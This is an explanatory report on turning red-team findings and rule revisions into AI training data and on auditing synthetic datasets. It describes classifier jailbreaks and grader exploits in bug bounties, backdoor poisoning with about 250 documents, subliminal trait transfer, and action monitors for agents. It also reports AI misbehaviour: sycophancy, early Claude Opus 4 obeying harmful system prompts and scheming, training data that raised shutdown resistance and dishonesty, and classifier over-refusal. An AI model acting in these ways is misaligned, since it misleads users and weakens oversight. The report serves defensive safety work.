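Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tested training on human findings more directly. Their system continued short stories, and a filter was supposed to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They chose injuries as a simple stand-in for failures that a developer cannot allow even once.

The researchers trained a basic filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then added the contractors' examples, the paraphrases and finally 4,904 examples that contractors had written with a special tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements. With each addition, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary examples, so a larger dataset could not explain any improvement.

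Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final filter as the basic one. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The final filter was no more likely to reject harmless text, so stricter filtering overall does not explain the difference.

The filter did not measurably improve on ordinary text. In a test with 2,447 injurious excerpts, the basic and final filters each missed two, and an intermediate version missed three. With so few errors, even this large test could hardly have detected an improvement. All versions achieved these low miss rates with a very strict cutoff, which rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts.

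Daniel Ziegler, who led the paper, later concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the original announcement had been too positive. He reported that the training had not reduced random failures or eliminated obvious ones. After about 40 minutes of work, a colleague got the filter to accept a story in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly.

Ziegler suspected that much of the improvement was narrow, because the filter had learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors reused simple tactics, and the team updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have made those tactics fail sooner and forced the contractors to find new ones. The contractors also had to get the filter's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. This favoured borderline cases, so the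 team had few examples of the most blatant failures to train on.

The experiment does not show that human adversarial training fails in general, because the filter was a small model that hadn't learned the new examples well. At an ordinary cutoff, it still accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples the team had held out for validation. Ziegler thought poor choices in the training process could explain the disappointing results. A larger model with more frequent updates might do better, but a developer would need to show that on attacks unlike those in its training data.

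### Training with and without red-teamed data

A more recent experiment tested red-teamed data on AI agents, which use tools and take a series of actions to carry out tasks. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each action before the agent takes it. The monitor can let the action go ahead, ask for clarification or stop it.

The researchers added 512 records of agents doing something unsafe, each paired with a harmless version. The two records are identical until the unsafe action, where one detail differs, such as who receives a file or whether the agent has permission to send it. To tell them apart, the monitor has to judge that action instead of reacting to a suspicious topic. Of the pairs, 328 targeted weaknesses revealed by the monitor's errors, and 184 targeted violations that were rare in the existing data.

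With these pairs in its training data, the monitor let fewer violations through and wrongly interrupted fewer harmless tasks. The tests came from five existing benchmarks and included none of the new examples. But the comparison version, trained without the pairs, had fewer examples overall, so some of the gain could have come from having more data. Ziegler and colleagues had ruled out that possibility in their experiment.

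Models did all the red-teaming in this experiment. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, generated the records and reviewed them. The results support training on data aimed at known weaknesses, but they don't show whether human red-teamers would have found more useful weaknesses to target.

Another part of the experiment supports including acceptable cases. When the researchers gave the monitor extra feedback only about violations, the share of harmless tasks it left alone fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. When they also gave it rules based on its own false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%. These changes are small given that repeated training runs of the full system typically varied by about 0.8 points, but they are consistent with the much larger effect in the WildTeaming experiment.

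### Findings that never reach the training data

Some findings never become corrective data. A developer may decide that a failure is too rare to be worth fixing, or block it with a filter instead of changing the model. Sometimes a tester notices a problem but cannot describe it precisely enough for anyone to act on it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it three days later. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but they had not explicitly asked testers to look for it and had no release evaluation that measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users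 and later admitted that this "was the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user tests overrule the testers' impressions. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, pointing out that developers weigh hundreds of signals before a release and that it can be very hard to identify what is odd about a model. Both points are reasonable. A developer that delayed every release over a vague concern might never release anything, but in this case the evaluations that overrode the testers' impressions did not measure the problem the testers had noticed.

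User approval was also poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because people often enjoy flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback.

OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This can reduce a problem within hours, but it doesn't change the training data, so the problem may return if the next model is trained on the same data.

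A fairly small experiment could have turned the testers' unease into a usable finding. A tester who suspected flattery could have written 50 messages in which users shared weak ideas, sent them to the old and new versions, and asked reviewers to count undeserved praise without knowing which version had written each answer. If reviewers found it in 5 of the old version's answers and 20 of the new one's, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance. The team would then have 20 recorded failures to group, trace and correct, and a figure to weigh against the positive results from the user tests.

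## How a finding becomes a revised principle or grading rule

Developers can also respond to a finding by changing the principles that models use to generate and grade training data. They then regenerate the examples that depend on the changed text and retrain. Editing a single sentence can change the data for thousands of situations that no reviewer or red-teamer has looked at.

### New examples or a new rule

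Suppose the model that wrote a marathon plan for a user with chest pain was trained on data generated under this principle: "If a user asks about a symptom that could be urgent, advise them to see a doctor." The principle didn't apply because the user asked about a training plan and only mentioned the pain. The developer could add corrective data or change "asks about" to "mentions" in the principle.

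| | Add corrective data | Revise the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 10,000 new examples | A few words |
| Reach | Situations similar to the examples | Every conversation generated or graded under the principle |
| Main cost | Checking the findings and their variants | Regenerating the affected data and rechecking the grader |
| Likely side effect | The model learns the lesson too narrowly | The model gives medical advice to people with ordinary aches |
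| How to undo it | Remove the examples and retrain | Restore the old wording and data, and retrain |

Suppose 40,000 of the million conversations depend on this principle. In 2,000 of them, a user mentions an urgent symptom in passing and the model ignores it. In another 6,000, a user mentions a minor symptom, such as sore legs. If the new wording corrects 1,500 of the first group but adds needless medical advice to 600 of the second, the edit has fixed most of the original problem but created a smaller one.

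A random sample of 200 from the 40,000 regenerated conversations would contain only about three of the 600 bad ones. It would be better to have an AI grader pick out the conversations where the new version recommends seeing a doctor and the old one does not. If it found all 2,100, a random 200 of those would contain about 57 bad ones, enough for reviewers to see the pattern.

Corrective data may not be enough if the AI grader still uses the old principle. During reinforcement learning, the grader could mark down the new advice as unrequested, and so train the model out of the behaviour the new examples had taught it.

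Restoring a principle's old wording takes seconds, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on the new data. So the developer needs to keep each version of the principles with the data and model it produced.

### Diagnosing the fault

Staff need to know what went wrong with a principle before they edit it. The marathon answer could have at least four causes, each requiring a different change.

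| Fault | What staff would find | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing principle | Nothing in the rules covers health risks | Write a new principle |
| Vague principle | Reviewers disagree about whether "asks about a symptom" includes mentioning one | Define the phrase or add examples |
| Conflict | Another principle requires the model to answer only what the user asked | State which principle takes priority, and when |
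| Misapplied principle | Reviewers agree that the answer breaks the rule, but the AI grader passes it | Correct or replace the grader and leave the principle alone |

A simple test is to give the conversation and the principle to several reviewers separately. If they agree with each other but not with the grader, the problem is probably the grader. If they disagree with each other, they should explain why, since rewording the principle only helps if they are reading it differently.

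Written reasons matter even when reviewers agree. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a user writes a nonsense sentence and two answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer answer and explained that the shorter one seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might write a rule favouring detail. Bell and colleagues also point out that rules drawn from ordinary conversations will underemphasise rare but serious harms, which is a good reason to use red-teamers' findings as well.

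A principle can also be sound but absent when it is needed, in which case rewriting it does not help. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an AI coding agent writes insecure code, the relevant principle may be missing, unread, misapplied, or applied so strictly that the program rejects valid input. A principle can also be absent in a data pipeline. Constitutional AI drew principles at random, so any particular principle would have played no part in the revisions for about three-quarters of the prompts.

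Errors are easier to diagnose when the grader's work is split into steps. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks contracts against a company's policy. A language model answers narrow true-or-false questions about the contract, such as whether a deadline is ten days or less, and a program applies formal rules to the answers. When the system misses a known violation, a model works out whether the question or the rule was at fault and revises that part. The system made the right decision 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a model that judged the contract against the policy directly. However, this approach suits contracts much better than it would suit qualities such as condescension.

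### How much a rule depends on its grader

The same list of principles can produce different labels depending on how it is applied. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models derive principles from three sets of human preferences and then use them to predict which of two answers people had preferred. They applied each list in two ways: in one, a model read all the principles and chose an answer, and in the other, each principle counted as one vote. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

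Different models agreed on which answer a principle favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. A developer that switches to a new AI grader may therefore be changing its rules in effect, even if their text stays the same, and should retest the grader as it would after changing the text.

Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles and rewrote others using examples where those principles had failed. With the revised principles, agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, but the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

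### Writing a rule at the right level

A principle can be too general to use or too specific to be worth having. Guo and colleagues tested this with three coding agents. When the agents saw a security test that their code had failed, they fixed the vulnerability 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they then wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts, almost the same as the 27.5% for agents that had never fixed one. The researchers gave agents that had not made the earlier fix different kinds of written guidance:

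| Guidance | Attempts with the same type of vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant published principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions for that exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of guidance clearly helped. Instructions for one task work best on that task, but someone has to know about the problem in advance and write new instructions for every other task. The restated principle is more useful because it covers a class of cases and still tells the agent what to check.

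PRECEPT uses the agents' failures to write principles at this middle level. Each principle specifies where it applies, what the code must do there and what must stay allowed, without naming the task that revealed the problem.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, use a similar form for instructions to models labeling medical terms in research abstracts. Their system groups the model's errors, takes the most common group and compares it with cases the model got right. It then writes a rule with a condition, an action and an exception. In one example, the model had overlooked medical conditions listed among a patient's features. The new rule was to label each one, except when the term only described something else, such as a gene. Kim and colleagues refined the guidelines on ten abstracts and tested them on 100 others. They found the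 approach promising but with substantial room for improvement.

### Retesting settled cases

Any edit to a rule can make the grader misjudge cases it previously judged correctly. To catch this, a developer can keep a set of conversations on which reviewers have already agreed and run the grader on them before and after every edit. The set should include plenty of acceptable answers as well as violations.

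Suppose the grader judges 380 of 400 settled cases correctly under the old principle and 388 under the new one. That gain of eight could mean the edit fixed 14 cases and broke six. Staff should read those six, because one of them could matter more than all the improvements. They should also repeat the test, because if the edit made no real difference and the 20 changes were random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

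Kim and colleagues' system includes two safeguards of this kind. It gives the model examples that it already labels correctly, with an instruction to keep those labels, and it discards the latest edit if the overall score does not improve. But the model may not follow the instruction, and the overall score can rise even when some correct cases break, so the previously correct cases are still worth checking one by one.

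PRECEPT applies a stricter test, running the agent with and without each revised principle and keeping the revision only if the code becomes more secure and still works about as often. On types of task that the system had not used to write its principles, the share of working code that was also secure rose from 79.7–81.9%, depending on the agent, to 97.1–98.5%. This is strong evidence that revised rules can help with new cases, but the agents read the principles while they worked and were not retrained. Guo and colleagues could also use automatic tests to decide whether code was secure, whereas for most conversations people would first have to decide what the right answers are.

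Some settled answers should change when the developer changes its policy. Staff can mark those cases before running the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away every broken case as intended.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of written rules used to generate training data and then revised after testing. The classifiers are separate models that screen requests to an assistant and its answers, and block those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The assistant is not trained on this data.

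*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules become training data. People write lists of restricted and permitted content. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, which are then translated, paraphrased and disguised to add variety. The classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new threat, developers can change the lists and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

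Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants and estimated that 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding one method that made the protected assistant answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that they spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

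None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When full detail was required, no report contained more than five answers. One report first seemed to contain all ten, but this was because a software error let testers see a little more text after a classifier had flagged an answer, and neither new data nor a new rule would have fixed that error.

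The testers also exposed a weakness in the grading. An AI grader awarded points when an answer contained details that an unprotected model would typically include. The most successful reports mainly exploited this scoring instead of defeating the classifiers, and some of their answers scored well because they were long and full of loosely related technical detail. Sharma and colleagues concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The remedy for this kind of fault is a better grading rule, since training the classifiers to block such answers could make them block harmless science questions more often.

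### Revising the list of permitted content

The prototype's biggest problem was over-refusal. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic learned this by measuring traffic. The red-teamers were looking for harmful answers and had no reason to report refusals of harmless questions.

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, which included school chemistry, common medicines and many subjects unrelated to chemistry. They also reset the thresholds for blocking, used more training data and more ways of varying it, improved the training settings and switched to a smaller model. When they applied the improved method to the weapons rules from the bug bounty, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also blocked more of the attacks in a sample from the original campaign, although nobody in that campaign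 had tried to defeat the new version.

The better-known figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons, so it is not directly comparable with the prototype's 44%. The effect on chemists was also larger than this average. This version wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in an easier test.

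The drop from 44% to 1.74% does not show how much the longer list contributed, because so much else changed at the same time. A separate experiment gives a better idea. The researchers trained classifiers for chemical weapons with and without the data generated from the list of permitted content, using the same set of other harmless examples in both versions. Including the data from the list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

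Examples of harmless content can help a classifier block harmful content. The researchers set the blocking thresholds to keep false alarms low, and a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can have a stricter threshold without refusing too many ordinary questions. The experiment shows that having a permitted list helps, but it does not measure the benefit of expanding the prototype's list.

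In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also found categories that a classifier refused too often, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier. They report that this reduced false alarms but give no figures. This is the clearest link in their account between an observed failure and an edit to the rules. They also list changes to the later system but do not connect any of them to a particular red-teamer's report.

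In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one team found a method that worked on all eight questions. The company reported that its AI grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions. A grader that refuses to grade harmful answers is poorly suited to judging them, although rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

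### When the rules are not the problem

Later tests revealed attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The original system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so neither had the full context, and better rules would not have supplied it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that judges each answer together with the request. To save computing power, a very lightweight check of the assistant's internal activity screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

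Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older design. Four of those 13 worked on every target question, and no method did so against the new system. These results are encouraging, but they rest on few vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time.

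The new system refused 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The 87% figure probably reflects other improvements and differences between the tests as well as the new design.

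### Contradictions in an assistant's principles

The rules for a whole assistant cover much more than a list of forbidden chemistry, so more of them can conflict. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution. Both companies update these documents frequently, and a new passage can contradict an old one in a distant section.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the Model Spec. In one example, the model should leave alone any part of a text that the user has not asked it to change, but code it writes for use should normally run without errors. If a user submits broken code and asks only for added comments and a reply containing nothing but code, the model cannot follow both rules. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and a reviewer could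 read them many times without thinking of this case.

The researchers divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and recorded when each applied and what it required. Checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules into 32 sets. They compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already determines which rule takes precedence when the levels differ. For each set, a language model had to describe a specific situation in which two rules applied and no answer could satisfy both. It also had to check that examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document did not resolve the conflict.

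The researchers confirmed five of the 13 possible contradictions the model reported, including conflicts over fictional portrayals and over reassurance that could become sycophantic. The search cost about $11 per confirmed contradiction, so a developer could afford to repeat it after every major edit. People would still need to check the results, since eight of the 13 were false alarms, and nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed.

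Testing models' behaviour is a less direct way to find these faults than reading the rules. A model may break a clear rule because it was poorly trained, and a real contradiction may go unnoticed if several models resolve it in the same way. Reading the rules avoids both problems, but it cannot show whether a model follows them.

Xie and colleagues reported all five contradictions to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally. Once a contradiction is found, the developer still has to decide which rule should take priority. In the code example, OpenAI could let the model fix the error, require it to leave the code alone, or allow a short warning outside the code. Each choice would suit some users and annoy others, and OpenAI would need to test the new wording on settled cases.

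## Faults that reading individual examples misses

A synthetic dataset can teach a model something unwanted even if every example in it would pass a spot-check. A quirk that is harmless in one example can become a problem when thousands share it. Text can also carry a trait of the model that wrote it without mentioning the trait. Spot-checks can also miss a few hundred bad examples among a million good ones, or the absence of data the model needed.

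### A harmless habit repeated too often

In late 2025, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

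A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which partly explained why the model kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. To explain the rest, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned these creatures with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

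That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. Some of the model's answers from reinforcement learning then became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well.

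Whimsical metaphors appeared too often across these examples, but a reviewer who read only one would have seen a good answer with a slightly whimsical metaphor and had no reason to reject it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Like the system prompt change after GPT-4o's flattery problem, the instruction suppressed the habit without changing what the model had learned.

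The evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins is strong, because comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in subject as the explanation. The effect of the fine-tuning data is less clear, because OpenAI does not report training a version of the model without those examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that told it to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the system prompt, but it named owls as its favourite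 animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student and broadly confirmed the result. Some effects were very large. When they extended the test to politicians, one control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But the effect was uneven. With the same base model, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect at all.

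Reading the numbers would not have revealed which lists came from the panda-loving teacher. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell that teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would have identified the panda-loving teacher's list about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that the teacher's prompt pushes its internal activity in a particular direction and this slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can fit those numbers better by moving in the same direction, which also changes what it says about animals. Consistent with this, the researchers could not produce a preference for some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by pushing the model directly, and preferences for those animals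 did not transfer through numbers either.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. To cut costs, many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of the weights were trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student with the smallest (lowest-rank) add-on then named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable.

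However, Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA itself is the cause. Other methods that restrict how freely a model can fit its data also strengthened the effect, as did adding more unique examples. Full fine-tuning also picked up the preference, but it needed far more data than a small add-on did. This matters for synthetic post-training, where production datasets can contain millions of examples.

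Cloud and colleagues thought that transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, and even between different model families. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a developer trains a model on answers from its own earlier versions.

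A preference for owls is harmless, but other traits may transfer the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a teacher that had been trained in that skill. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour transferred through filtered records of agents' actions. The actions in those records were, if anything, less consequential than the base model's, so a reviewer might have judged the data safer than usual.

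All these experiments used teachers that were deliberately given a strong trait. A real pipeline mixes data from many prompts and sometimes several models, which may dilute any one trait. How often traits transfer by accident in real pipelines is unknown.

### Predicting what readable examples will teach

Experts also struggle to predict what a model will learn from ordinary prose. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that look normal but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. One dataset contained everyday questions that had nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

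Machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and tried to choose which of eight behaviours each would produce. Each dataset had about 150 examples, and participants could read all of them. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guesses. Random guesses scored that high because many of the datasets produced several behaviours.

A leading AI model was right in 86% of trials. However, about 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the human experts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims that neither people nor leading models can effectively spot such signals before training.

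The search had favoured datasets with hard-to-predict effects, so experts might do better on ordinary training data. But Ye and colleagues cite a case where the problem occurred in practice, with a dataset on business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The data had made the model more dishonest, which emerged only after its release.

### When the number of bad examples matters

Some bad examples are easy to recognise but too rare for a reviewer to come across. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate attempts to corrupt training data by planting documents in it. The documents created a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

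The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Most of this work concerned pretraining, but in smaller fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

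If 250 of a million fine-tuning examples are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including any of them, by the formula used earlier for clean samples. A 95% chance would take about 12,000 reads, or 600 hours at three minutes each. If the dataset grew to ten million examples with the same 250 bad ones, the chance for a sample of 1,000 would fall to about 2.5%, but the attack might work just as well.

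The planted examples all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, so 250 unrelated accidental defects would probably do less damage. A faulty prompt template is a closer comparison, because it can produce hundreds of examples that all train the model to make the same mistake.

### Data that is missing

Reading individual examples can't reveal a fault caused by the absence of good ones. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes early versions that followed harmful system prompts. In a simulated test, one version instructed to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early versions were instructed to help sell sham medical products through a health app, and they complied almost every time.

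Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Reviewers could have approved every example in the other datasets and still missed the omission.

Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely fixed the behaviour. In the system card, however, Anthropic says that it did not think the missing dataset was the only cause, and that it needed several different changes to its fine-tuning. The final model rarely followed such prompts.

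Examples can also lack necessary context. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment in which a model played a part in a fictional scenario, but not the system prompts that explained the fiction. An early version of Claude sometimes treated details of the scenario as real, including a fictional chicken company supposedly involved in its training. Anthropic mostly corrected this with targeted training data.

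### Comparing datasets

Developers can look for these faults by comparing whole datasets, training a small model on the new data, or testing the finished model. How well each check works depends on the fault.

| Fault | Comparing word and topic counts | Trial training | Testing the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overused habit | Works well if an older dataset lacks the habit | Works if testers count words in many answers | Works, but only after the expensive training |
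| Hidden trait | Little use | May work with the same base model | May work if testers look for the trait |
| A few hundred planted examples | May work if they share an unusual phrase | Unlikely to work without the trigger | Unlikely to work without the trigger |
| Missing data | Works with a list of what should be there | Works if the trial uses the full mix of data | Works if testers try the missing situation |

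Suppose a word appears in 400 of a million older conversations and 1,100 of a million new ones. A random sample of 300 new conversations would have a 28% chance of including the word at all. A program that counts the conversations containing the word in both datasets would find a difference of 700. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 80.

A program can compare how often every word and short phrase appears in a new dataset and an older one, so nobody has to suspect a particular word, such as "goblin", in advance. Many differences will have harmless causes, such as a new set of biology questions, so people still need to read examples of the biggest changes. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned them would have removed useful data. The older dataset also has to be free of the fault, because if both datasets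 come from the same model that overuses "goblin", the counts may look normal.

Finding missing data requires a list of what the dataset should contain, because comparing the dataset with its previous version will not reveal a topic missing from both. A developer could list situations such as harmful system prompts, set a minimum number of examples for each, and count the examples when the data is assembled and again just before training. The second count is needed because a completed dataset can still be left out of the final mix.

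### Training a small model first

A developer can test new data by fine-tuning two copies of a small model, one with the data and one without it, and comparing their answers to the same prompts. If the data raises the rate of an unwanted behaviour from 1% to 3% of answers, 100 answers from each copy would include about one case and three cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 10 and 30, which is hard to attribute to chance.

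Testers should include ordinary questions as well as direct ones. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen", the name of their base model, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to ordinary questions. Comparing word counts across the two copies' answers could catch a change like this even if no one thought to ask about animals.

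There is some evidence that side effects carry over from small models to larger ones. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find their datasets, then trained five other models on them, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five. This fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects AI auditors had found hardest to predict.

These figures do not measure how many problems a trial would catch. The search kept only datasets that affected the small model, so it could not measure how often a dataset affects a large model but not the small one. Some side effects did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training, which is a good reason to run a trial more than once.

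A trial for hidden traits should use the same base model as the final training, because transfer between different models is weaker. The training method matters too. Fully fine-tuning a model on a small part of the data could miss a trait that the full dataset would transfer. A low-rank add-on may be more sensitive, since Feng and colleagues found that it picked up preferences from much less data, but it could also flag traits that the final training would not transfer.

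### Testing the finished model

Red-teaming helps most when the fault produces an obviously bad answer to something a tester would think to try, as when a model follows harmful system prompts. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed those results largely, though not entirely, to the model's willingness to follow such prompts.

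A backdoor is much harder to find this way. Testers are unlikely to guess an arbitrary trigger, and the model behaves normally without it. Word counts may help if the trigger is an odd phrase that appears in 250 examples and nowhere else, but an attacker could choose a common phrase.

Hidden traits can also depend on the system prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to test questions. When the prompt called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%. Red-teamers should therefore test a model under the system prompts used in training and in the released product, as well as prompts of their own.

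Researchers can also examine the model itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model they tested by examining its weights. Those traits were simple and planted, whereas a production model changes in many ways at once.

Once somebody has found a fault in a model, the model's internal activity can help trace it to particular training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this approach on OLMo 2's preference training and found contaminated examples that made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained distracting material. Removing those examples reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and removing all data from the models that produced them reduced it by 85%. The method grouped unusual behaviours automatically, but people still had to decide which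 groups were worrying.

Red-teamers looking for harm would have had little reason to report a joke about a goblin. Users and employees noticed the habit because they talked to the models every day and kept seeing the same joke. A developer can ask staff to report oddities that seem too trivial to count as failures, then count how often each one occurs in a large set of answers.

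## Whether human checking can grow with the data

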